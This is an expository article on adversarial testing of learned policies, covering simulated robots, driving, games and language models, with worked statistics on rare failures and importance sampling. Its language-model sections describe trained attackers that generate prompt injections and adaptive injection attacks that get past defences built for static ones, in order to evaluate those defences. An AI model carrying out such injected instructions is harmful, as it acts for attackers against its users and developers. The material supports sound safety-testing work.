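# Adversarial testing of learned policies whose failure modes shift during training

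## What is being tested, and what changes during training

Adversarial testing is the deliberate search for inputs on which a system fails. Here the system is a learned policy, which is a program, usually a neural network, trained to map what it observes to actions or text. Engineers use adversarial tests to judge whether a policy is safe enough to release. They also use the failures in further training so that the policy stops making them. Testing is harder while the policy is still changing. Further training usually makes failures rarer, but it also shifts them to different inputs, so a set of hard tests chosen for an earlier version can miss the current version's failures. Researchers have seen this problem in simulated robots and cars, Go programs and language models.

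### A humanoid that must stay standing

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained policies to keep a simulated human body upright. The body can move in 21 independent ways. At each time step, the policy receives 67 numbers describing the joints and their motion, and outputs commands to the joints. Each trial, called an episode, begins when the simulator puts the body into a starting pose. The policy then controls the body for at most 1,000 steps, and the episode counts as a failure if the head drops below 0.7 metres.

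The starting pose is the input, written x. Uesato and colleagues took about 60 million poses from recordings of another trained policy. They left out the first ten seconds of each recording and every recording that ended in a fall, so that standing should be possible from each remaining pose. The natural distribution, D(x), describes how often each input occurs in ordinary use. In this experiment, sampling from it means drawing a pose at random from the collection.

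Training took roughly 275,000 episodes. A checkpoint, written θ in formulas, is a copy of the policy saved during training. An adversary is anything that chooses inputs to make the policy fail, such as a person with a list of awkward poses, a search program, or a second neural network.

The same pose can end in a fall on one occasion and not on the next, because the policy and its surroundings both contain some chance. Failure on a given input is therefore a probability. Let f(x,θ) be the probability that checkpoint θ fails in an episode that starts from x. Nobody observes f directly, since a single episode yields only a yes or a no. The overall risk of the checkpoint is the average of f over the natural distribution:

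p(θ) = Σ D(x) · f(x,θ), summed over all inputs x.

For the median humanoid policy that Uesato and colleagues tested, p was about 1 in 110,000, low enough to make random testing very expensive.

The failure probability p depends on both the policy and the distribution D of test conditions, which the tester must choose. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, tested a cruise-control system under a uniform distribution over its starting conditions. That choice is legitimate, but the resulting risk does not predict collisions per trip, which would require knowing how often each starting condition occurs in real traffic.

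### Fewer failures, and different ones

Training shrinks the values of f and changes which inputs produce the largest ones. A hypothetical example with three groups of starting poses shows the difference between these two effects.

| Starting pose | Share of ordinary episodes | f, early checkpoint | f, late checkpoint | Share of all falls, early | Share of all falls, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
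| Upright | 90% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 20% | 15% |
| Deep crouch | 9% | 0.40 | 0.0001 | 78% | 2% |
| Leaning back | 1% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2% | 83% |

The overall risk of a fall drops from 4.6% to 0.06%, a factor of almost 80. Most falls now occur in poses that lean back, rather than in crouching poses as before. A failure mode is a group of inputs, like these poses, on which the policy fails in a similar way. A tester who kept using the crouching poses because they were once the hardest would now see one fall in 10,000 episodes, fewer than the six in 10,000 that occur in ordinary use.

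The last two columns come from dividing each group's contribution, D(x)·f(x,θ), by the total p(θ). The resulting shares define exactly "where the failures are". Uesato and colleagues consider a special case in which these shares would not change during training. In this case the failure probability is a product, f(x,θ) = g(x)·h(θ), where g(x) is the difficulty of the input and h(θ) is the weakness of the checkpoint. Training would then reduce every failure probability in the same proportion, so h(θ) would cancel in the ratio and the hardest pose would remain the hardest. They add that the split does not hold exactly in practice.

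Their own experiments partly support this. The failures moved during training, but in most cases the old ones still helped to find new ones. They reran trained humanoid policies from the starting poses that had caused falls during training. One of the five policies fell from none of these poses, although it still fell from others. The median policy fell after about 10,000 episodes started from these poses, a tenth of the number needed with random poses.

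The shrinking is also not steady. Uesato and colleagues measured 50 checkpoints from the later part of one training run, with 160,000 episodes for each, and found that reliability rose and fell, so the final checkpoint was not a safe choice. Some of the variation must be noise, since a policy that falls once in 110,000 episodes will show only one or two falls in 160,000, and two of the 50 checkpoints showed none. But the weaker checkpoints fell often enough to distinguish them from the good ones.

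### One failure, every kind of failure, or the overall risk

A tester may want to find a single failure, find at least one example of every failure mode, or estimate p(θ). *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides the goals slightly differently, into falsification (finding any failure), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure probability. The most likely failure is still only one failure, so coverage of all the modes should be a separate goal for a policy that engineers intend to repair.

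A method can do the first of these jobs perfectly and fail at the others. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) uses a balancing pendulum as a demonstration. A controller holds the pendulum upright while random forces disturb it, and it can topple to the left or to the right. The input here is a whole sequence of disturbances. Suppose that in ordinary use the pendulum topples left once in 100,000 trials and right three times in 100,000, and that an adversary has learned to push only left. The adversary topples the pendulum on every trial but completely misses one of the two failure modes.

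Its estimate of the risk is also wrong. The raw failure rate of 100% doesn't measure how often the policy fails in ordinary use, so the tester has to correct it by importance sampling. The tester runs the tests under a chosen distribution Q(x), then multiplies each result by D(x)/Q(x), so that inputs the adversary picked too often count for less. The corrected average is right in expectation only if Q gives some chance to every input on which the policy can fail. Here Q leaves out some of those inputs, and the estimate settles at 1 in 100,000, a quarter of the true risk. More trials would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it. This danger is real because falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, according to Delecki and colleagues, and Dietrich and colleagues find that they usually cover a limited part of the failure space.

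Estimating the risk is more demanding, but it also accomplishes much of what the other tasks require. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) makes this argument for all three tasks on the survey's list, since a tester who has mapped where the failures lie and how likely each is has already found individual failures and can identify the most likely one. An accurate risk estimate does not ensure coverage, though, because a mode that causes 2% of the falls hardly affects the estimate of p, even if the tester misses it. In the table above, leaning back was such a mode at the early checkpoint, but it caused 83% of the falls by the late one.

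### Fixed, scheduled and responsive adversaries

Adversaries for a policy in training differ in whether and how the test distribution Q changes as θ changes. A fixed adversary, such as a saved list of 1,000 difficult poses, uses the same Q for every checkpoint. A scheduled adversary changes Q according to a plan made in advance, for instance by tilting the starting poses one degree further after every 10,000 training episodes. The plan continues whether or not the policy has learned to cope with the previous tilt, and it can only expose failures that its designer thought of.

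A responsive, or nonstationary, adversary changes Q in response to changes in the policy. It might run trial episodes on the current checkpoint and concentrate on the region where falls occur, or it might be a network that trains against each new checkpoint. Whether an adversary is fixed or responsive depends on how engineers use a method as well as on its design. For example, a search program that starts afresh on every checkpoint is a responsive adversary, but if engineers reuse the list of poses it found last month, that list is a fixed one.

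Even an adversary that adapts closely to the policy throughout training can miss failures if it tests for only one kind at each stage, as the one-sided pendulum adversary did.

### Testing a policy and training on its failures

Testing does not change the policy's parameters θ, so running more episodes improves the tester's knowledge of f(x,θ) without changing its values. Once engineers train the policy on the failures, θ changes, and the earlier results describe only the policy as it was before that training.

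Such training also shifts which failures occur, for two reasons. First, it lowers f on the inputs the adversary supplied and on others that the network processes similarly, but does not push f down on the rest, so the remaining failures can make up a larger share of the total. If training removed every fall from a crouch at the early checkpoint in the table and changed nothing else, the risk would drop from 4.6% to 1%, and the share of falls that come from leaning back would rise from 2% to 10%, although that weakness would be no worse. Second, a network uses the same parameters for all its inputs, so an adjustment that fixes one failure can create another on an input that the network previously handled correctly.

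*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) describes an experiment that shows both effects. In a game between two simulated humanoids, the runner wins by reaching a finish line and the blocker wins by stopping it. The runner was the policy under test, so the input was the blocker's behaviour. The researchers froze the runner and trained a blocker against it. This blocker stayed on the ground in contorted positions and won about 87% of the games, because observing it made the runner fall over without any contact. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time.

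They then trained the runner further against this blocker, whose win rate dropped to about 10%. A new blocker, trained against the repaired runner, won at least as often as the first one had, but by tripping the runner. It also beat the original runner, which suggests that the runner had been vulnerable to tripping from the start and that a more easily exploited weakness had hidden this. The repair also caused a new failure, because the runner forgot how to play a normal opponent. Mixing normal games into the training reduced this damage, though the normal opponent still won 57% of its games, up from 48%. These results come from one runner in one game, so they show that repair can shift failures in both of these ways, but not how often it does.

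The kind of adversary therefore matters even more in training than in testing. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) made a small comparison using classifiers instead of policies. One model trained on a fixed set of inputs altered to fool an earlier, frozen model. Another trained on alterations that the training program regenerated as the model changed. New attacks on the finished logistic-regression models, at the largest alteration size reported for them, succeeded 46.8% of the time against the first and 2.4% against the second. The figures for the fixed set are averages with no record of the individual runs, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

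### The same terms for a language model

For a language model, the input is a prompt, or a document, e-mail or web page that the model reads while it works. Adversarial testing of such models is usually called red teaming. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained an attacking model to produce prompt injections, which are texts that try to make a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. The attacker could alter one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and the policy under test, the defender, failed if it carried out the attacker's goal.

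When the policy is a language model, a judge has to decide what counts as failure. The judge may be a short program that checks, for example, whether the model revealed a secret number, or it may be another language model applying a written standard. Judges make mistakes, so in practice f(x,θ) becomes the probability that the judge records a failure. When Wallace and colleagues replayed a collection of human-written attacks against GPT-5.6, the judge recorded one successful attack, and human inspection showed that it had graded the answer wrongly.

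The natural distribution is also harder to specify, because almost all the web pages a model reads contain no attack, and how many will contain one depends on what attackers choose to do in the future. Researchers therefore tend to report an attack success rate instead of p(θ). This can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success and the attacker makes ten attempts per case, the first rate is 5% and the second is about 40%. Wallace and colleagues use both meanings, in different experiments.

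The division into fixed, scheduled and responsive adversaries still applies if adversaries are classified by their attacks rather than their parameters. Wallace and colleagues compared a frozen language model that wrote attacks without access to the defender, the same kind of frozen model that could test its attacks on the defender and revise them, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. The frozen model with access is responsive because its attacks depend on how the current defender reacts. An adversary that is updated on a timetable can also be responsive. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), every round consists of two updates of the attacker followed by one of the defender, and the 96 harmful requests behind the attacks never change. The adversary is still responsive because the wording of its attacks depends on what succeeded against the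 current defender.

Failure modes also shift in this setting. During one of Wallace and colleagues' training runs, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a class of attack, and the attacker then switched to another.

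## How rare failures defeat random testing

The simplest way to estimate the risk p(θ), called Monte Carlo estimation, is to draw inputs from the natural distribution, run the policy on them and count the failures. This requires no adversary and no idea of where the policy is weak, and the estimate is right on average. But when failures are rare, it takes many tests.

### How many tests it takes

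If a policy fails with probability p in each of n independent tests, the chance that the tester sees no failure is (1−p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−np). After 1/p tests, when the tester should expect one failure, this chance is still 37%. After 2/p tests it is 14%, and after 3/p tests 5%. (An appendix by Uesato and colleagues puts the figure for 2/p tests above 50%, but the limit they use gives e^(−2), or 14%.)

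The same formula gives an upper bound on the risk after n episodes without a failure. Setting (1−p)^n to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. A policy with a higher risk would fail at least once in more than 95% of runs of that length, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound. The bound depends only on the number of episodes, so after 10,000 without a failure it is about 1 in 3,300, whether the policy never fails or fails once in 110,000 episodes.

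When failures do occur, the share of failed tests estimates p. A single yes-or-no result has variance p(1−p), so the average of n results has variance p(1−p)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives a relative standard error of √((1−p)/(np)), which is the typical error as a fraction of the true risk. For rare failures, this is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, so reducing the error to 10% requires about 100 failures, no matter how many tests that takes.

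Applied to the median humanoid, with a risk of 1 in 110,000, the formulas give these values:

| Random episodes | Chance of seeing no fall | 95% upper bound if there is no fall | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 91% | 1 in 3,300 | 332% |
| 110,000 | 37% | 1 in 37,000 | 100% |
| 275,000 | 8% | 1 in 92,000 | 63% |
| 330,000 | 5% | 1 in 110,000 | 58% |
| 1,100,000 | 0.005% | 1 in 370,000 | 32% |

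A tester needs about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the roughly 275,000 used in training. In their experiments, Uesato and colleagues needed 510,000 random episodes to estimate the risk to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. That number is consistent with a simple calculation. The tester expects between four and five falls in 510,000 episodes, and the estimate is usually off by more than a factor of three only when zero or one occurs. Uesato and colleagues needed far fewer episodes when a failure predictor chose the starting poses.

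Finding one fall by the simulated humanoid took 77 hours of simulation on average, but engineers can divide that work among many processors. Testing cars on real roads is much slower. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put the rate for human drivers at about one fatality per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need 300 million miles without a fatality to claim with 95% confidence that its car's fatality rate is no higher than this, and 30 billion miles to claim that it is a hundred times lower.

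While a policy is still training, the count of failure-free episodes also restarts at every checkpoint. Episodes run on an earlier checkpoint bound the current one's risk of failure only if the current one is no worse.

### Too few failures to learn from

Rare failures slow down training as well as testing. In a typical training step, the program runs a batch of episodes, computes a gradient from each one (the change to the parameters that would improve the result), and updates the parameters using the average gradient. If one episode in 110,000 ends in a fall and a batch holds 1,000 episodes, about 99 batches in 100 contain no fall, and the updates from those batches carry little information about how to prevent one.

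*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) compares two estimates of the gradient when only a small share ρ of the training data consists of critical events. One averages over all the data, and the other counts every ordinary event as zero. The paper proves that if the gradients from ordinary events average out to zero, both estimates are correct on average, but the second has lower variance. If the squared size of a gradient also does not depend on whether the event is critical, the first estimate has at least 1/ρ times the variance of the second, or at least a million times the variance when one event in a million is critical.

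Liu and Feng conclude that the variance of the full average grows exponentially with rarity, which they define as the negative logarithm of ρ, so the variance would grow in proportion to 1/ρ. But their theorem concerns the ratio of this variance to that of the restricted estimate, and under the theorem's own assumptions the ratio can grow without the full average becoming any noisier. If individual gradients stay the same size while ρ falls, the variance of the restricted estimate shrinks and that of the full average hardly changes. The main problem is that the signal weakens, because the average gradient is ρ times the mean gradient of the critical events and so shrinks towards zero while the noise around it stays the same. Liu and Feng mentioned this falling signal-to-noise ratio in the 2022 version.

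For a given accuracy, the full average then needs data in proportion to 1/ρ², and the restricted one in proportion to 1/ρ. If one episode in 1,000 is critical, the full average needs roughly a million episodes and the restricted one roughly a thousand. Ignoring ordinary episodes therefore greatly reduces the data needed, but random sampling still produces few critical episodes. The relative standard error of the restricted gradient is at least √((1−ρ)/(nρ)), the same expression as for the risk estimate.

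It is less clear how well the theorem fits a policy that is itself improving, because its assumptions suit different stages of training. Liu and Feng expect gradient size to be independent of critical events mainly at the start, when the parameters are random, but a humanoid falls constantly at that stage, so falls are not yet rare. Falls become rare late in training, when a fall with its large penalty probably produces a much bigger gradient than an uneventful episode, which would make the factor smaller than 1/ρ. The assumption that gradients from ordinary episodes average out to zero holds only late in training, once the policy has learned most of what it can from them. Liu and Feng illustrate this assumption with an adversary, a model that learns to drive the surrounding cars dangerously and has nothing to learn from quiet traffic.

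Liu and Feng argue that critical events include near-misses as well as failures, because the gradient has to reflect both successful escapes and crashes. The share ρ can then be much larger than the failure probability p, and the training signal fades more slowly than the number of failures. Engineers can also raise ρ by changing the training inputs. Uesato and colleagues trained their simulated driving policies on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks had, which cut the failure probability roughly 20-fold.

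The exact factor of 1/ρ is therefore doubtful for a policy late in training. But when training inputs come from the natural distribution, each batch does contain less information about failures as the policy improves.

### Why average return hid the unreliable checkpoints

The humanoid whose reliability rose and fell during training may be an example of this weak signal. Uesato and colleagues ran 160,000 episodes on each of its 50 checkpoints, which were saved every 70,000 training updates, and used 231 days of processor time in total. Even with that many episodes, the relative standard error of the estimated failure rate is 83% for a checkpoint that falls once in 110,000 episodes, compared with 25% for one that falls once in 10,000.

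Engineers usually track training by the average return, the total reward per episode, which tends to rise steadily. The humanoid's reward was proportional to the height of its head, with a large penalty for falling. Suppose the penalty for a fall is ten times the reward for a full episode. Falling once in 10,000 episodes then lowers the average return by 0.1%, and falling once in 110,000 lowers it by 0.009%. An elevenfold difference in risk changes the return by less than a tenth of a percent, and a slightly straighter posture could easily outweigh that.

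Uesato and colleagues suggest that reliability fluctuated because training included too few falls to push the failure probability down. This explanation fits the data, but others might too, and the measurements come from one training run. A likely mechanism is that updates that improve ordinary standing also change the responses to rare poses, and most batches contain no fall to counteract the change.

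A small random test is also not enough to choose a checkpoint. When the 50 checkpoints were compared by random testing, 36 had not fallen once after 500,000 episodes, more than training had used, so the tester would have had no basis for choosing among those 36. The failure rate of 1 in 110,000 comes from a checkpoint that Uesato and colleagues had selected for reliability with their failure predictor, so the final checkpoint of a run may well fail more often, which would make its failures easier to find.

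### Rare failures at deployment scale

A language model in public use answers far more queries than any test contains. If one answer in a million is harmful and users send a million queries a day, the model gives one harmful answer a day on average, and at least one on 63% of days.

Trying a prompt only once can miss a rare failure, because the model samples its answer with some randomness. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

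Some of these failures could be errors by the automated judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself mark 63% of the requests as failures. But the same judge marked only 17.9% for Olmo, so its errors are unlikely to explain most of the result for Llama. Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling, using answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

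When failures are rare, a small random test most often estimates their risk as zero. How much that error matters depends on how the tester will use the estimate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods for estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in small language models. Methods that searched for inputs that trigger the rare output often found none and returned zero. Another method, which recombined the model's internal activations, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. When errors in either direction were penalized roughly equally, a splitting method, which reaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones, often did best. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the method that overestimated could score better. A tester deciding whether to release a model would usually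 have reason to prefer an overestimate to an underestimate.

### Forecasting the worst query

A tester can measure how close the model comes to failing and extrapolate, instead of searching for failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is roughly Q(1,000) and the tenth highest is roughly Q(100). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that −log(−log Q(n)) often rises in a nearly straight line with log n. The paper fits this line to the ten highest values in the test and extends it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

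Suppose that Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. Then −log Q shrinks by a third as the number of queries rises from 100 to 1,000. If the trend continues, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, so Q(10,000) is about 1 in 460 and Q(100,000) is about 1 in 60. Asking each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably have produced no failures.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, scoring each request by the probability that the model would give one specified harmful answer. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a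 simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

These experiments also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, a language model given one fixed instruction for each substance. Real prompts are more varied. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

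Part of the forecast error comes from noise in the highest test scores, which by itself tends to make the forecast too high. The forecast can also fail because the true curve bends away from the line, or because deployment contains a dangerous kind of prompt that is missing from the test. Random testing can miss a rare kind of prompt just as it can miss a rare failure. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, in which prompts try to extract a secret password, the most dangerous kind made up 0.32% of the prompts. A deployment of 891 prompts includes that kind 94% of the time, but a test of 44 misses it 87% of the time, and it then can't be detected from a line fitted to the other prompts' scores.

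The shape of the curve also depends on the model's parameters, so Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned models to make the forecast more accurate. This cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold in the password experiment and, with a gentler form of training, about threefold on the toxic prompts. Ordinary training can also change the curve, without making it easier to extrapolate, so a tester has to measure the scores and fit the line again for each new checkpoint.

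## Why a fixed set of adversarial tests goes out of date

A saved set of difficult tests needs far fewer episodes than random testing to find failures, because it runs every episode on inputs where failure is likely. But those inputs were chosen for an earlier version of the policy. As training changes the policy, the set loses its advantage over random testing and can end up measuring almost none of the remaining risk.

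### What reweighting can correct

Importance sampling weights each result by D(x)/Q(x) to turn results on chosen tests into an estimate of the ordinary risk p(θ). If the tester draws inputs x₁, …, xₙ from Q and records Cᵢ = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ Cᵢ · D(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ), summed over the n tests.

On average, an input x contributes Q(x) · f(x,θ) · D(x)/Q(x) to the risk estimate. Q(x) cancels, leaving D(x) · f(x,θ), the input's contribution to the true risk. The cancellation requires Q(x) > 0, so the estimate is unbiased only if the test distribution Q covers every input that occurs in ordinary use and on which the policy can fail. The one-sided pendulum adversary did not meet this condition. Because f depends on θ, a test distribution can meet it for one checkpoint and violate it for the next.

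If a tester drew a saved list of inputs at random from Q and nobody used it in training, the formula stays unbiased for later checkpoints, averaged over the lists the tester might have drawn. But testers usually keep only the inputs on which an earlier policy failed. Such a list leaves out every input that the earlier policy always handled correctly, so testing on it cannot reveal later failures on those inputs.

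### An example with two regions

Suppose that regions A and B each make up 1% of natural inputs and that the policy fails only in those regions. At first it fails on 10% of the inputs in A and 1% of those in B, for a total risk of 0.11%. Training then cuts the failure rate in A to 0.01% and doesn't change the rate in B, so the total risk drops to about 0.01%.

Tests confined to A capture 91% of the risk before this training and 1% after it. Reweighting doesn't help, because Q is zero throughout B. The estimate before training is slightly too low (0.10% instead of 0.11%), but the estimate after training settles at 0.0001% when the true risk is about 0.0101%.

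Adding a few tests from B removes the bias, but the suite is still inefficient. If 99% of its tests come from A and 1% from B, it finds a failure in B about once in 10,000 tests. Random testing finds these failures at the same rate, since 1% of random inputs also fall in B. A suite drawn entirely from B finds one failure in 100 tests.

The same loss makes the risk estimate less accurate. The table gives the number of tests needed for a relative standard error of 10%, calculated from the variance of p̂.

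| Test distribution | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 91,000 | 990,000 |
| 99% A, 1% B | 9,000 | 980,000 |
| 1% A, 99% B | 83,000 | 20,000 |

The suite built around A is at first ten times as efficient as random testing but ends up no more efficient, even though its tests have not changed and the weakness in B was there from the start.

### Three causes of decay

A fixed set of adversarial tests can go out of date because the policy was trained on them, because its failures now occur on different inputs, or because it gained abilities or tools that make new kinds of input possible.

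When engineers add the failures they find to the training data, the policy may learn to pass those particular tests without fully correcting the weakness behind them. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) trained a simulated driving policy on generated adversarial traffic and measured its failures on two sets of scenarios, one of which had also been used to choose the training settings. On that set, failures fell by 100% at one value of a parameter and by 43% at another. On the separate set, they fell by between 30% and 37.5%. Much of the improvement carried over, but a tester who saw only the 100% figure would have concluded that the policy no longer failed. The policy also accelerated far less on the separate set, so some of the improvement there may have come from driving more timidly.

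A suite can become less informative in this way even if no test enters the training data, because choosing between checkpoints by their test scores also fits the chosen policy to the tests. Suppose 50 checkpoints are equally reliable and each fails three tests on average. If their results are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one passes every test by luck, and engineers would pick that one. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) describes the same danger in automated searches for a better harness, the software that surrounds a language model and controls its tools. A search guided by its own evaluation set can raise its score by fitting quirks of the benchmark, for instance with rules that recognise surface features of known attacks.

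The usual remedy is to hold some tests back. Gray Swan, which runs competitions to attack AI models, gives each developer the attacks on its own models to use in training and reserves another part of its data for future evaluations.

Held-out tests do not help when the failures have moved. In the two-region example, a new sample from A would be as uninformative as the old one, even if the policy had been trained on neither. Tests from an adversary that closely fits one policy may be especially likely to go out of date. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) found that a traffic-scenario generator fine-tuned against a particular driving policy learned to exploit that policy's specific weaknesses. A later version of the policy may not share those weaknesses.

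New tools change the natural distribution as well as the policy. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* covers language models that act as agents, carrying out complex tasks for a user. Once such a model can read its user's e-mail, every incoming message is an input that no earlier suite could have contained. Suppose the policy in the two-region example gains a tool that accounts for 5% of its uses, and it fails in one of every 1,000 of those uses. The tool adds 5 failures per 100,000 uses to the previous total of about 10, and the old suite detects none of the new failures.

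New abilities can also make a policy fail tests it used to pass. A model that cannot write working code passes any test that asks it for harmful code, but it may start to fail the same test once it learns to program. A tester who deletes tests because no policy has failed them may remove some that a more capable version would fail.

New tests help to tell these causes apart. If the policy fails more often on new inputs from region A than on the saved ones, training or selection has probably fitted it to the saved inputs. If it does well on both but fails in region B, the failures have moved from A to B. If the failing inputs could not have reached the earlier version, the suite has to cover a new part of the input space.

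### How far an old adversary carries over

When the policy has changed only slightly, an old adversary should still work. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, prove a bound of this kind for two-player games in which the adversary plays against the policy under test, the victim. They measure the change in the victim by its KL divergence, which is zero when two policies choose every action with the same probabilities and grows as their choices diverge. If the divergence is at most ε in every state of the game, an adversary trained against a nearby victim instead of the true one loses at most

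γ · √(2 ln 2) · R/(1−γ)² · √ε.

Here γ is the discount factor, which shrinks a reward for each step of delay, and R is the largest difference between the two players' rewards in a single step. The loss is therefore at most of order √ε.

The theorem compares the best return an adversary could achieve against each victim, which assumes a newly trained adversary each time. By the same argument, a fixed adversary's return also changes by no more than this bound when the victim changes. The old adversary therefore falls short of the best new one by at most twice the bound, which is still of order √ε.

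The constant in front of √ε is large, though. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, it is about 11,700, while the return always lies between −100 and 100. Once ε exceeds roughly 0.0003, the bound is wider than that range and rules nothing out. At that ε, the two policies differ in at most about 1% of their choices in any state. The guarantee may cover neighbouring checkpoints, but probably not ones thousands of updates apart.

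The bound also requires the policies to be close in every state, including states that rarely occur in training, where training controls the policy least. If a policy is deterministic, its KL divergence from the earlier version becomes infinite as soon as its chosen action changes. The theorem concerns only the adversary's score, not which failures it finds, so an adversary could keep its full score with an old attack while the policy developed a new weakness elsewhere.

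Bui and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to show what can happen when the victim changes a lot. An adversary trained against a victim that always plays rock learns to play paper and wins every game, but it loses every game if the victim switches to scissors.

### Replaying old failures

The theorem does not establish how well old tests work after ordinary training. Uesato and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They reran old falls, which reduced the number of episodes needed to test the median humanoid by a factor of ten. Their prioritized replay adversary starts with the most recent failures and switches to random testing when the list runs out. In the worst case, no saved pose caused a fall, so the adversary went through the whole list before it began random testing. Testing then took 220,000 episodes, compared with 180,000 for random testing alone.

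The two-region example suggests why replay usually helped. A random collection of the early policy's failures would be 91% from A and 9% from B. After training, the policy would fail about once in 1,000 tests on this collection, ten times as often as on random inputs, and nearly all of those failures would come from B. An adversary that concentrated on A because failures were easiest to find there would have saved hardly any tests from B. Failures collected during ordinary training may therefore stay useful for longer than those collected by an adversary that looks only for the easiest failures to find. Still, the policy has had the chance to learn from every failure collected during training, which could explain why no saved pose could topple the humanoid.

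In the driving experiments of Uesato and colleagues, replaying tracks that had caused crashes in training didn't work. The policies had trained on sharper turns than ordinary use involves, so fewer than 20 of these tracks could occur there. None of those caused another crash, and the adversary immediately fell back on random testing.

### Adversaries that learn

A fixed adversary may also be easy to avoid because it is predictable. In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to cross a six-by-six grid without colliding with a moving adversary. The agent could see the cells next to it. In two versions, the adversary patrolled back and forth over three or five cells near the goal. In another, it learned from experience and received a reward for each collision. After 2,000 training episodes,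 the agent collided with the five-cell patrol in 0% of episodes, the three-cell patrol in 7% and the learning adversary in about 40%, averaged over 50 runs.

The agent trained separately alongside each adversary, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent that had mastered the patrols would do against the learning adversary. The learning adversary also started in the agent's own starting cell and could go anywhere, while the patrols stayed near the goal, so some of the extra collisions may come from this freedom of movement and not from learning. Still, the result shows that a collision rate near zero against a scripted opponent is weak evidence of safety against other opponents. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) makes the same criticism of scripted traffic, which cannot respond to the tested car.

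McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, trained programs to defend a simulated computer network against one attacker and then tested them against another. One attacker heads straight for the critical server, while the other tries to take over the whole network on the way. A defender trained against the direct attacker scored −19.0 against it and −104.1 against the other, where zero is the best possible score.

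The wandering attacker is harder to stop regardless of training, since even a defender trained against it scored only −61.0. So about 43 of the 85 points lost reflect the defender's lack of practice against this attacker, and the rest reflect the attacker's greater difficulty. Neither attacker learns, so a defender's performance against one fixed opponent can be a poor guide to its performance against another. McFadden and colleagues also reviewed 66 papers that apply reinforcement learning to security. Of these, 23 did not address changes of this kind in their task, most often because they assumed a fixed attacker.

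In driving, *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Policies trained on a more static set of adversarial scenarios lost more performance on other kinds of scenario than a policy trained on attacks of varying intensity.

For language models, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared static attacks with adaptive ones, which respond to the defence. Several of the best defences against static attacks kept those attacks' success rates low, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them in up to 50% of test cases. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the static ones come from 420 cases and the adaptive ones from 40 of those cases, chosen because they were vulnerable. A rate of 50% means 20 successful cases, and if the adaptive attack had failed on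 the other 380, its rate over all 420 would have been about 5%. The true gap could therefore be modest or very large.

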